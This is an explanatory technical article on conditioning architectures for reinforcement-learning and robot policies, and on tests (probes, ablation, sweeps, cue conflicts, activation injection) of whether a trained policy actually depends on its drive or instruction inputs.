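# Conditioning architectures that keep a learned policy dependent on its motive signals

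## What is a motive signal, and when does a policy bypass it?

A motive signal is a variable that designers build into an artificial agent to set what it currently pursues, such as a simulated hunger level or a weight that sets how much speed matters relative to battery life in a delivery robot. The signal feeds into the agent's policy, the learned function that turns inputs into actions. Making a network's output depend on such an extra input is called conditioning. Engineers can append the signal to the policy's other inputs (concatenation), multiply internal features by values computed from it (multiplicative gating), or both scale and shift those features (feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM). They can also use a second network to turn the signal into the policy's own weights (a hypernetwork), or give each objective a separate output that predicts future reward (a value head).

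None of these designs guarantees that the trained policy will use the signal. Training selects for performance, and a policy can perform well even if changes in its hunger variable don't affect what the agent does. The policy bypasses the signal when hunger should affect the agent's behavior but doesn't.

### Reinforcement learning and drives

Most agents of this kind learn by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. *Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) sets out the standard formalism. At each step the agent is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r$. The policy assigns a probability to every action in every state. The agent tries to maximize the sum of its future rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor $\gamma$, often about 0.99, for every step of delay. The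 value function $Q(s,a)$ is the discounted sum the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. An agent that has learned $Q$ for the best policy only needs to pick the action with the highest value. Many agents instead learn the policy directly and also train a critic, which predicts future reward and whose predictions are used to update the policy. The critic and the policy are different functions, so they need separate tests.

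The reward itself can come from the agent's body. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, describe the internal state as a list of regulated quantities $H = (h_1, \dots, h_N)$, such as glucose and temperature, each with an ideal value or set point $h_i^*$. The drive is the distance between the two:

$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_i|^n\Big)^{1/m}$$

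With $m = n = 2$, this is straight-line distance. The reward for an outcome that moves the body from $H$ to $H'$ is $r = D(H) - D(H')$, the amount by which the drive falls.

An agent that is 0.4 short of energy and 0.3 short of water has a drive of $\sqrt{0.16 + 0.09} = 0.5$. A meal worth 0.4 closes the energy gap and lowers the drive to 0.3, so the reward is 0.2. If an agent with full energy and the same lack of water eats that meal, it overshoots the energy set point by 0.4. Its drive rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and the reward is −0.2. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025) points out that food at or beyond the set point carries a negative reward. Keramati and Gutkin also proved that, if the agent discounts the future, the policy that collects the most of this reward is the one that minimizes discounted deviations from the set point.

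The drive determines what a meal is worth, but whether the policy receives the drive as an input is a separate design choice. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, give their agent its deviations from its set points directly, alongside its view of the outside world. Sokoloski, Majnik and Berens (2024), in *A computational approach to visual ecology with deep reinforcement learning*, compared agents with and without such an input. Their agents foraged in a simulated field, and the reward at every frame equalled current satiety, a number from 0 to 100. Agents with a satiety input lived longer. They paused in front of food when they were nearly full, stood still more than twice as often as the others, and wasted much less nourishment. Among agents without the input, those with a memory could infer their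 satiety from past events, and satiety did predict their value estimates. Yet they wasted even more food than agents with no memory. A network can evidently carry information about a need without using it to control the relevant behaviour.

### A network with a motivation input

Shuvaev, Tran and colleagues (2021) built one of the plainer designs in *Neural Networks With Motivation*. Their agent moves around a six-by-six grid divided into four rooms, which offer water, food, sleep and play. Motivation for each resource rises by one per step up to a ceiling and drops to zero when the agent enters the matching room. The reward for being in a room equals the current motivation for what it offers. A network with three hidden layers of 100 units each receives 36 numbers that encode position, simply concatenated with four that encode motivation, and outputs a $Q$ value for each of five moves. Because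 four inputs could easily have too little influence among 36, Shuvaev and colleagues scaled the motivation values to a variance of 9, compared with 1 for position.

The best strategy depends on the ceiling. Moving back and forth between two rooms yields a reward of 1 per step. A 12-step loop through all four rooms yields 10/3 per step when the ceiling is high, but only 2/3 when it is 1. Across 41 networks with ceilings from 1 to 100, the agents found the strategy that suited their ceiling. Shuvaev and colleagues then trained 41 more networks with the motivation inputs set to zero, while the true motivation still determined the rewards. Only one of these learned the loop, and 13 did worse than a random walk.

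The motivation input clearly helped the networks learn, but it is less clear whether a trained network still needs it. The next move at each square of the loop is always the same, so position alone is enough to follow it. A network could learn the loop using its motivation inputs and then keep circling with those inputs disconnected. Results from another network come closer to showing dependence. It received the ceiling as an extra input, trained on ceilings from 1 to 10, and switched strategies with its weights frozen. At a ceiling of 15, outside its training range, it produced a new loop with a pause that earned slightly more than the ordinary one (3.36 per step against 3.33). But the ceiling and the motivation values changed together, so the result does not isolate the effect of either.

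### The forager at the fork

A smaller example makes bypass precise. A forager stands at a fork with food on the left and water on the right, and can reach only one. Its hunger $h$ and thirst $t$ run from 0 (at the set point) to 1. If a meal and a drink restore equal amounts, then under the straight-line drive above, food is the better choice when $h > t$ and water is better when $t > h$.

We can test whether the policy uses its hunger signal $h$ by changing $h$, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the action changes. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey et al., 2021) formalizes a broader version of this test. A policy responds to a variable $X$ if some intervention $do(X = x)$, which forces $X$ to the value $x$ regardless of its usual causes, changes the decision under at least one setting of the background randomness. There is a response incentive on $X$ if every optimal policy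 responds to it. This definition includes effects that reach the decision through other variables. In one of the paper's examples, a model that predicts students' grades never receives an applicant's race, but it can respond to race through the applicant's high school, which it does receive. A test for motive signals should also hold the other observations fixed, because otherwise a policy that watches a hunger lamp on the agent's body would pass as one that reads the hunger variable.

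A policy bypasses a supplied signal when it fails to respond to that signal in situations where the best action depends on it. The forager can fail in three ways. It may go left whatever its drives. It may rely on a visible cue. If thirst in training usually came with a hot sun, the policy may turn right in glare and left under cloud. Or it may respond to hunger alone, going left when $h$ exceeds 0.5 and right otherwise. The table changes one thing at a time from a cloudy baseline with $h = 0.8$ and $t = 0.5$.

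| Policy | Baseline | Hunger cut to 0.2 | Thirst raised to 0.9 | Glare added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | food | water | water | food |
| Fixed behaviour | food | food | food | food |
| Reliance on the cue | food | food | food | water |
| Response to hunger only | food | water | food | food |

Fixed behaviour is easy to miss when one need dominates. *Interoceptive Attention as Dynamic Homeostatic Prioritization in a Foraging Agent* (Grimbly, Kuske and colleagues, 2026) studies a forager that can sense only some of its needs sharply at any moment. On layouts where hunger mattered most, a version that always attended to hunger survived as often as one that attended to the most urgent need (0.83 for both). When the most urgent need alternated between food and water, the fixed version fell 23.5 percentage points behind. The parallel with a learned policy is loose, because this agent plans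 its moves and only its attention is fixed, not its actions.

Reliance on a cue is also well documented in robotics. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) gives such models a new but feasible instruction in a familiar scene, and finds that they often carry out the behaviour they learned for that scene instead. In a cue-reliant forager, thirst and right turns would go together on nearly every trip, so its logs would look as reassuring as a robot's record in its training scenes.

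The nearest parallel to a policy that responds to one drive but not another comes from agents that take preference weights over several objectives. *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a training shortcut that rewrites stored experience as if the agent had been pursuing the outcome it got. The shortcut hurt performance in 19 of 36 combinations of algorithm and environment, as the critic's coverage shrank to the narrow range of preferences the agent had visited. Testing only preferences inside that range could miss the damage.

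### When ignoring the signal is correct

Suppose the water at the fork has dried up and the forager is short of energy. Food is now the best choice at every level of thirst, so a policy that ignores $t$ makes no mistake. This is justified insensitivity. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, there is no response incentive, because at least one optimal policy does not respond to the variable. The looping agent in the four rooms is arguably another example once its loop is under way.

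*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) gives an example with a real drive. One agent has food and can eat it or pass it to a partner that has none. Each has an energy level that is either high or low. When the first agent's reward depended only on its own energy, it rarely passed food, even when its network received the partner's energy level as an input, because eating was always its best action whatever the partner's level. Yoshida and Man then added half of the partner's drive to the agent's own. With the same input, the agent now passed food mainly when the partner's energy was low, because the partner's level now affected its reward.

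Whether a policy's insensitivity to a motive signal is justified or counts as bypass depends on the range of situations considered. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) reports that removing a robot policy's instruction cut success from 95.8% to 9.2% on a set of tasks that share one scene, but by at most 11.2 points on the other sets, where the scene itself reveals the task. Ignoring the instruction does little harm on those other sets, but it becomes bypass as soon as someone gives a different instruction in one of their scenes. Likewise, a forager that has only ever been thirsty in the sun has lost nothing by responding to the sun instead of its thirst. Bypass is best judged over the conditions in which the designer intends the agent to work, which are usually broader than the training set.

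### Why it matters, and where the evidence comes from

One reason to give an agent explicit internal variables is transparency. Moerland and colleagues list communicating an agent's internal state to people among the uses of emotion models. But an auditor who reads $h = 0.9$ off a display can use it to predict what the forager will do only if the forager's behaviour depends on $h$. If the policy always goes left, where the food is, the auditor's forecast will be correct only until thirst overtakes hunger. An operator who sets hunger to zero will also fail to keep the agent away from the food.

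The usual measurements give little warning that a policy is bypassing its motive signal. *Measuring Language Transfer in Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot policy whose apparent 84.6% success with Greek instructions was illusory, as one extra run with wrong instructions would have shown. Across six policies in the same paper, training loss varied by 1.4% while success in Greek ranged from 9.2% to 66.6%. Probing a network's internal activity can also mislead. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) finds robot policies that fail to go for the target named in the instruction, even though a simple probe can recover that target from their internal activity.

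Few experiments test drives directly. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) did so in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, using an agent trained in Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game. They froze the network, took thousands of game states, and changed only the agent's health and its internal water or food level. Then they measured how much visible water or a visible cow added to the critic's estimate of future reward. At low health, water added more when the internal water level was empty than when it was full in 98.47% of states, and the figure for food was 99.82%. This is strong evidence that the critic depends on these levels, but weaker evidence about the agent's behaviour, because they did not check whether the chosen action changed, and they only used states from five steps before the agent drank or ate.

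Most of the remaining evidence comes from substitutes for motive signals. These include written instructions in robotics, preference weights in multi-objective learning, goals to reach, physical properties of the body and terrain, and target returns. A target return is the total reward the agent should collect. The Decision Transformer is a policy that predicts actions from a sequence of past states, actions and desired returns. Its target shrinks as rewards come in, much as hunger shrinks with eating. *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer* (2024) reports that the return this policy achieves does not match the target.

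None of these signals is a drive. An instruction usually stays the same for a whole task, whereas a drive drifts and the agent's actions reset it. Any conclusion about drives from these experiments is therefore an inference. That inference is probably most reliable where the failure comes from redundancy, since a policy can neglect any input that duplicates another, and less reliable where it depends on the size of an effect in one network.

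## How can one test whether behaviour depends on the signal?

The forager has two drives and one choice, so a small table can show how it behaves. A trained network needs more systematic tests. Researchers can decode the signal from the network's internal activations, remove the signal, vary it across a range of values, put it in conflict with visible cues, or overwrite the activations. These tests are listed roughly from weakest to strongest. Decoding only observes the network, but establishing causal dependence requires changing something and watching what the agent does, as the other tests do.

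### Decoding the signal

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations, the numbers its internal units produce. If a probe can predict hunger from the forager's activations, they contain information about hunger. But researchers train the probe separately, after the network is finished. The review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out that the probe's accuracy therefore shows a correlation, but doesn't establish whether the network uses the property to produce its output.

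A probe can recover a signal from a network even when the signal doesn't affect behaviour. Suppose a network has two internal units, $z_1 = h$, which carries hunger, and $z_2$, which carries cloud cover. Its score for turning left is $s = 0 \cdot z_1 + 1 \cdot z_2$. A probe that reads $z_1$ recovers hunger perfectly, but hunger has no effect on the score. Something similar is likely whenever designers concatenate the signal with the other inputs, because the first layer mixes all its inputs whether or not later layers use the result.

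Real networks behave this way too. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020), probes detected a character in synthetic strings well above chance even when that character was random noise, irrelevant to the network's task. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026), Grant, Zhao and Wang trained probes on several VLAs. The probes identified the instruction type with over 99% accuracy, including in models whose behaviour barely changed with the instruction on some tasks.

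A failed probe does not prove that the policy bypasses the signal either. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the probe may be too limited to find the information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that, in image models that count objects, probes could read the count clearly from some late activations that no longer affected the answer. Probes recovered little from some middle-layer activations, even though replacing those activations changed the answer.

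*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a probe for true and false statements to measure the gap between what can be decoded from a language model and what affects its outputs. Switching off features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of the model's outputs. Switching off the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and switching off random features flipped 1%.

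### Removing the signal

The next step is to remove the information and see whether behaviour changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) does this by erasing a property from the network's activations. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) adds the precondition that the test task should be solvable only with the property and that the model should already do well at it. Otherwise, behaviour may stay the same because the model is right to ignore the property, as the forager is right to ignore thirst when the water has dried up.

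A simpler test is to remove the signal at the input. Grant and colleagues gave robot policies an empty instruction on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. On tasks where several goals share a scene, the success rate of π0.5, a vision-language-action model, fell from 92.6% to 5.8%, and that of OpenVLA-OFT, another such model, fell from 98% to 12%. On tasks where the scene reveals more about the goal, π0.5 fell from 91.0% to 31.6%, but OpenVLA-OFT fell only from 100% to 96%.

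A large drop shows that the policy needs something in the input, but not that it uses the content as intended. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 *not* to do a task, it completed the task in 96.7% of 30 episodes, slightly more often than with the ordinary instruction (86.7%). Changing the object named in the instruction had no detectable effect on where the arm ended up. The instruction seems to act more as a cue for a learned routine than as a description of what to do.

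A drive signal is hard to remove, because zero hunger is a meaningful value. A forager that stops eating when an engineer sets $h = 0$ is behaving correctly. If the engineer instead feeds in a value that never occurred in training, the forager may fail only because the input is unfamiliar. A better control is to use hunger values from randomly chosen other moments in the forager's logs, which are individually plausible but carry no information about its current state.

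### Sweeping the signal

A sweep sets the signal to a series of values and checks whether behaviour follows in the right direction. De las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, proposed a measure for agents that take a preference weight for each objective. They run the agent with $n$ weight vectors $W$ and record its returns $V$, the discounted reward it collects on each objective. For objective $d$, they rank the weights $W^d$ and the returns $V^d$ and compute Spearman's correlation:

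$$\rho^d(W,V) = \frac{\operatorname{cov}\big(R(W^d),\, R(V^d)\big)}{\sigma_{R(W^d)}\,\sigma_{R(V^d)}}$$

Here $R$ replaces each value by its rank. A correlation of 1 means that a higher weight always brings a higher return on that objective, and −1 means that it always brings a lower one. If returns don't vary, the correlation is undefined, so a complete bypass can show up as a missing value instead of a zero. The measure also ignores the size of the change, so an agent whose food intake rises only from 0.450 to 0.454 scores 1 if it rises with every increase in the weight.

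Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy, Many Styles*, developed measures that include size, for humanoid robots with adjustable walking styles. They sweep the weight of one objective $k$ through $M$ evenly spaced values $\alpha_1 < \dots < \alpha_M$. The other weights share what remains in the proportions of a reference preference $\mathbf{w}^0$. When the swept weight is $\alpha$, every other objective $j$ therefore gets the weight

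$$w_j = (1-\alpha)\,\frac{w^0_j}{\sum_{l\neq k} w^0_l}$$

Let $J_{jk}(\alpha)$ be the score the agent achieves on objective $j$ when the weight of objective $k$ is set to $\alpha$. The Preference Reward Responsiveness (PRR) matrix contains the average slope of each objective along each sweep:

$$\text{PRR}[j][k] = \frac{1}{M-1}\sum_{i=2}^{M} \frac{J_{jk}(\alpha_i) - J_{jk}(\alpha_{i-1})}{\alpha_i-\alpha_{i-1}}$$

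Self-PRR is the effect of a weight on its own objective. Cross-PRR is its average effect, ignoring sign, on the other $K-1$ objectives. Selectivity divides the mean of the first by the mean of the second:

$$\text{Self-PRR}_k = \text{PRR}[k][k], \qquad \text{Cross-PRR}_k = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j\neq k}\big|\text{PRR}[j][k]\big|, \qquad \text{Selectivity} = \frac{\overline{\text{Self-PRR}}}{\overline{\text{Cross-PRR}}}$$

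With evenly spaced values, the intermediate terms of the PRR sum cancel. What remains is the last score minus the first, divided by the width of the sweep, so a dip in the middle has no effect. Rank accuracy covers that gap. It is the share of all pairs of sweep points at which the higher weight brought the higher score:

$$\text{RankAcc}_k = \frac{1}{\binom{M}{2}}\sum_{a<b} \mathbb{1}\big[J_{kk}(\alpha_b) > J_{kk}(\alpha_a)\big]$$

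Suppose the forager can now also turn back and rest. We send it to the fork 100 times at each of five hunger levels while holding thirst at 0.5, then do the same for thirst while holding hunger at 0.5. We can vary one drive alone because drives don't have to sum to one. The invented results below are the shares of trips that end at food or water.

| Level of swept drive | Hunger swept: food | Hunger swept: water | Thirst swept: food | Thirst swept: water |
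|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.34 |

As hunger rises, the food shares have ranks 1, 2, 4, 3, 5. When there are no ties, Spearman's correlation equals $1 - 6\sum\delta^2/(n(n^2-1))$, where $\delta$ is the difference between paired ranks. That gives $1 - 12/120 = 0.9$. Nine of the ten pairs are in the right order, so rank accuracy is also 0.9. Self-PRR is $0.70 - 0.10 = 0.60$, and Cross-PRR is 0.20, the size of the fall in water trips.

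The forager tends to make fewer trips to water as thirst rises. Water trips have ranks 5, 4, 2, 3, 1, so the correlation is $1 - 228/120 = -0.9$ and rank accuracy is 0.1. Self-PRR is −0.10 and Cross-PRR is 0.10, because a thirstier forager goes to the food slightly more often. The policy appears to respond to thirst as if it were weak hunger.

Selectivity, however, is $0.25 / 0.15 \approx 1.7$, and any value above 1 is supposed to mean that signals move their own objectives more than they disturb others. The strong response to hunger hides the reversed response to thirst, which is a good reason to report each drive separately. The correlation of −0.9 is also less certain than it looks. With 100 trips per level, a share near 0.4 typically varies by about 0.05 by chance, so a drop of 0.10 could be noise. A thousand trips per level would probably show whether the drop is real.

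A drive such as hunger falls after the first meal, so the tester also has to hold it at the chosen level artificially or restart the agent after each choice.

### High scores without controllability

De las Heras Molins and colleagues also tested whether the usual scores for multi-objective agents would detect an agent that cannot respond to preferences. Their conditioned agent used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. It received the preference weights by concatenation, and its critic had a separate output for each objective. They compared it with two agents that never saw the weights: ordinary PPO trained on a single reward, and the multi-objective version without the weight input.

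For each algorithm, they trained 30 agents with different random seeds in each of three games: Tetris, a multiplayer version of Snake, and a simplified online battle arena (MOBA) in which teams of five try to destroy each other's base. They then selected the best runs and evaluated the conditioned agent at 30 evenly spaced weight vectors.

Two of the standard scores are hypervolume and expected utility. Hypervolume is the volume of possible outcomes that the agent's results match or beat, measured from a poor reference point. Expected utility averages over preferences, but for each preference $\mathbf{w}$ it takes the best outcome $\mathbf{v}$ in the agent's whole set of results $\mathcal{F}$:

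$$\text{EU}(\mathcal{F}) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}\Big[\max_{\mathbf{v}\in\mathcal{F}} \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{w}\Big]$$

The agent gets credit for that outcome even when acting under a completely different preference. An agent that plays well but ignores its weights can therefore score highly. Each group of three numbers in the table shows the results for ordinary PPO, the multi-objective agent without weights, and the conditioned agent.

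| Game | Hypervolume | Expected utility | Spearman correlations, conditioned agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOBA | 1.330 / 0.345 / 0.365 | 2.31 / 1.65 / 1.69 | experience 0.737, avoiding death 0.520, destroying towers 0.056 |
| Snake | 1.168 / 0.310 / 1.021 | 1.99 / 1.76 / 1.97 | avoiding death 0.959, food −0.160, eating other snakes' remains −0.655 |
| Tetris | 0.127 / 0.118 / 0.428 | 5.68 / 5.71 / 5.82 | clearing several lines 0.874, fast drops 0.733, rotation 0.695 |

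Ordinary PPO beat the conditioned agent on both scores in MOBA and Snake, though only narrowly on expected utility in Snake. The conditioned agent came first only in Tetris. In Snake, the two agents tied at 0.783 on cosine similarity, which compares the direction of the weights with the direction of the returns.

The highest and lowest correlations both come from the conditioned agent in Snake. A higher weight on avoiding death made it die less, but a higher weight on eating remains made it eat fewer of them. De las Heras Molins and colleagues suspect a problem in the reward design, which is consistent with the penalty for one death being as large as the reward for eating remains 100 times. The correlations for food in Snake and towers in MOBA were not statistically significant. Because these are the selected runs, the results show that a well-performing agent can have a weight that has no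 effect or the opposite of the intended effect, but they don't show how often this happens in training.

In another demonstration, which is closer to a drive, the researchers switched the weights halfway through a Tetris game from dropping pieces and clearing lines to rotation alone. After a short lag, which they attribute to the network's memory, the agent rotated pieces much more often. A test of a policy with memory should therefore allow a few steps before counting a missing response as bypass.

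### Setting the signal against visible cues

A policy can pass a sweep run in its training surroundings and still have learned the wrong thing. Testers can expose this by combining a signal with surroundings that did not usually accompany it in training, as with the hungry forager in bright glare. In robotics, the LIBERO-CF benchmark pairs new instructions with familiar scenes.

*Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) includes a coffee-making task in which a robot must grasp one of two objects. The instruction names the target either by position ("top" or "bottom") or by colour ("red" or "blue"). The test pairs instructions and layouts in new combinations, but every object and location appeared in training, so the robot has already learned the movements. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model went for the correct object.

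| Model | "top" | "bottom" | "red" | "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 100 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| Being-H0.5 | 100 | 30 | 95 | 45 |
| π0.5 | 65 | 50 | 70 | 35 |

A robot that ignored its instructions and always reached for the upper object would get one instruction in each pair right, for an average of 50%. Being-H0.5 came fairly close to that pattern (the red object was on top). π0.5 often stalled, perhaps because the word and the image indicated opposite movements.

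GR00T-N1.6 scored 5% on both colours, far worse than if it had ignored the instruction. In training, "red" had been paired with a downward movement, and the word now triggered that movement even though the red object was at the top. The model's behaviour depended strongly on the instruction, but it had learned the wrong meaning. The researchers had frozen its vision encoder and language model during fine-tuning, so the false association presumably formed in the parts that turn the output of those two components into movement.

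A drive could go wrong in the same way. If food was always on the left in training, the forager may have learned that hunger means "turn left". At the usual fork, it would pass every sweep with a correlation of 1. If testers then swapped the food and water, it would walk to the water more reliably the hungrier it got. Testers need to vary the layout as well as the drive to tell this apart from real food-seeking.

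### Replacing internal activations

In activation injection, researchers record a network's activations during one run and write them over the activations in another. If behaviour follows the inserted activations, it depends on some information they contain.

In the ICLR version of their study, Grant and colleagues applied this to three architectures: π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT and ACT, a small policy with no language input. They ran more than 25,000 rollouts, or complete attempts at a task. π0.5 appeared to do as well with an empty instruction as with the correct one. When they injected activations from a normal run into a run with an empty instruction, the actions became almost identical to normal ones (cosine similarity 0.999). Probes could still tell the instructions apart with 99.3% accuracy. They concluded that the language pathway was "read but not used".

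That conclusion was too strong. The study has since grown to six models and more than 420,000 rollouts, and the expanded version found the fall from 92.6% to 5.8% with an empty instruction. Grant and colleagues now hold that language matters when the scene leaves the goal unclear, and that how much it matters varies between models. The original injection was also weaker evidence than it looked, because the inserted activations came from runs with the correct instruction and could have carried that instruction along with the image.

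Injecting activations from a *different* task is more informative. When the researchers did this in the part of π0.5 that generates movements, 99.6% of 1,968 episodes followed the path of the source task instead of the one requested. With random activations of the same magnitude, paths resembled the source task's only at chance level, so disruption alone doesn't explain the effect. On a physical robot arm, injection made the arm perform the source task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, against 1 of 97 control trials. When the researchers moved the source object 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still went to the old position in all 50 trials, so these layers evidently encode movement to a location more than a goal.

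To find the goal in π0.5, they replaced the instruction with meaningless filler and added a single direction to the activations at the instruction's position. They computed this direction from the difference between runs with the real instruction and runs with filler. π0.5 then completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 139 with the real instruction, 12 with filler alone, 6 with a random direction and 2 with the direction for another task.

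For a forager, one can similarly run the same situation at $h = 0.2$ and $h = 0.9$, then add the difference in activations to a third run in which the hunger input stays low. If the forager turns toward the food, that internal difference controls its choice. Adding the difference in activations between low and high *thirst* should not have the same effect.

A failed injection is harder to interpret. In π0.5, the edit worked at layers 2 and 5, after a pilot at layers 9 and 13 had found no effect. In OpenVLA-OFT, it did only slightly better than filler (8 of 30 episodes against 6), even though removing the instruction greatly reduces that model's performance on the same kind of task. The edit also only supplied a goal where none was present, so the results don't show whether an inserted goal can override a competing one.

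Unlike people who study finished robots, designers of a motive signal can set the input directly, which is enough to establish dependence. Injection is most useful afterwards, for finding where the signal gets lost.

### A test protocol for a drive variable

1. Choose situations in which the best action changes with the drive, and work out the correct action at each level beforehand. Add a few in which it shouldn't change, such as a fork with no water.
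2. Freeze the policy's weights. Set the drive to at least five levels from the same starting state, and keep the other drives and everything the agent can see fixed, including any hunger lamp on its own body. If the policy has memory, let it run for a few steps.
3. Record the actions as well as the critic's predictions. For each drive, report the correlation, rank accuracy, Self-PRR and Cross-PRR, with enough trials to separate a small response from noise. Run the same test on an agent trained without the drive input, to see how much these numbers vary by chance.
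4. Break the pairings from training. Put a hungry agent among the cues that used to accompany thirst, then swap the positions of food and water. The agent should follow the resource, not the cue or the side.
5. If it fails, use probes and injection at several layers to find where the signal stops having an effect. Include random edits of the same size and edits for another drive as controls.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at intervals during training and after every round of fine-tuning, with the same situations each time.

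## Why does training leave a motive signal unused?

A policy can fail these tests even if it is wired correctly. If the surroundings nearly always reveal what the agent needs, a policy that uses only the surroundings does almost as well in training as one that uses its drives. How much performance it loses by ignoring its drives depends partly on whether the agent learns by imitation or from reward.

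### The cost to an imitator

Many policies learn by predicting what a demonstrator did. Let $a$ be the demonstrator's action, $m$ the motive and $s$ everything else the policy observes. Entropy, written $H$, measures uncertainty in bits, and the toss of a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. $H(a\mid s,m)$ is the uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who knows both $s$ and $m$. It is also the lowest average loss, $-\log_2 \pi(a\mid s,m)$, that any policy can reach. A policy that ignores the motive can get no lower than $H(a\mid s)$. The gap between the two is the mutual information between action and motive, given the state:

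$$I(a;m\mid s) = H(a\mid s) - H(a\mid s,m) = H(m\mid s) - H(m\mid s,a) \le H(m\mid s)$$

The second equality holds because the action tells an observer as much about the motive as the motive tells about the action. The inequality holds because the entropy of a discrete motive is never negative. If $L_{s,m}$ and $L_s$ are the lowest losses with and without the motive, then

$$L_{s,m} \le L_s \le L_{s,m} + H(m\mid s)$$

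*APT* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2026) derives this bound for vision-language-action models, with the camera image as $s$ and the instruction as $m$. *LangForce* (Lian, Yu et al., 2026) gives essentially the same argument.

For the forager, let $m$ record whether hunger or thirst is greater, and suppose the two cases are equally common. With no cue, $H(m\mid s)$ is 1 bit. If the sun predicts the greater need correctly 95% of the time, $H(m\mid s)$ falls to $-0.95\log_2 0.95 - 0.05\log_2 0.05 \approx 0.29$ bits, and at 99% it falls to 0.08 bits.

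An imitator that ignores its drives incurs this extra loss in full at the fork, because a demonstrator who always turns toward the greater need reveals the motive by turning. On the path leading up to the fork, the right action is the same whatever the motive, so ignoring the motive adds no loss. If one step in 50 is a fork, the average extra loss with the 95% cue is about 0.006 bits per step, which would be easy to miss on a training curve.

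When the cue is 95% reliable, ignoring the drive still increases the imitation loss, because the best possible imitator uses it. Lian and colleagues write that the bound prevents a model from learning any dependence on the instruction beyond what the image already captures, but this follows only when $H(m\mid s)$ is exactly zero. Xu and colleagues add that an action module starting from random weights will drift toward the vision-only policy because it is simpler. This is plausible, but they don't prove it.

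Drives may be more exposed to this problem than instructions, because hunger follows from what the agent has eaten. In the four-room grid of Shuvaev and colleagues, a network with memory could compute all four motivation values from the time since it last visited each room. If $s$ includes the agent's history, $H(m\mid s)$ would be zero, and training on the data would not favor the motivation input over the reconstructed values. A policy that used the reconstructed values would look normal until an operator changed the motivation input by hand.

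### What instructions are worth in robot data

Lian and colleagues ran three pilot experiments to see how much worse a robot policy performs without instructions. They compared a VLA trained on images alone, with the instruction masked, to one trained on both. The table gives success rates, in percent, for the first two pilots. RoboCasa is a set of simulated household tasks, and the other four rows are the parts of LIBERO.

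| Test | Images only | Images and instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa (24 tasks) | 44.6 | 47.8 |
| LIBERO Spatial | 90.2 | 97.8 |
| LIBERO Object | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| LIBERO Long | 86.0 | 92.0 |
| LIBERO Goal | 9.8 | 97.4 |

In most of these tests, a policy can identify the task from the scene alone. But in LIBERO Goal, several tasks share the same objects in the same arrangement, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove. The suite has ten tasks, and 9.8% is about what a policy would score by guessing among them.

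The third pilot used BridgeDataV2 and Fractal, two large collections of real-robot recordings. The image-only model reached an action loss of 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the model trained with instructions. Lian and colleagues call these losses comparable, although the first is about 60% higher. Still, they suggest that a model can fit much of the training data from images alone. In SimplerEnv, a simulation that looks quite different from the recordings, the image-only model had a success rate near 0%, while the same architecture trained with instructions reached 55.2%.

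The pilots measure how much the success rate drops when a model has no instructions, which was 3.2 percentage points in RoboCasa and 87.6 in LIBERO Goal. They don't show that a VLA ignores its instructions, because the model they compared against the VLA never received any. The VLA's 97.4% success rate in LIBERO Goal shows that an ordinary VLA will learn to use its instructions when the scene alone doesn't determine the task.

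Showing that a model neglects instructions it receives requires changing the image while keeping the instruction. Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) did this in *LA4VLA* with a VLA they had trained on short movements such as "move upward to approach the target". In 100 cases, they held the instruction and the robot's state fixed and measured how often the predicted movement went in the instructed direction, where chance is 0.5. The score was 0.98 with the usual image, 0.63 with the image masked, 0.66 with an unrelated image of the same scene, and 0.35 with an image from a movement in the opposite direction. In the last condition, the image therefore outweighed the instruction more often than not. The bypass was incomplete, however, because a policy that followed only the image should have scored close to zero in that condition. The score of 0.63 without an image also suggests that the words kept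 a little influence.

### How datasets create the cue

These cues enter robot datasets through the way people collect the data. The largest open collection, Open X-Embodiment, combines many separately recorded sub-datasets, most with fewer than ten tasks. A background or camera angle can therefore identify the sub-dataset, and so the likely task.

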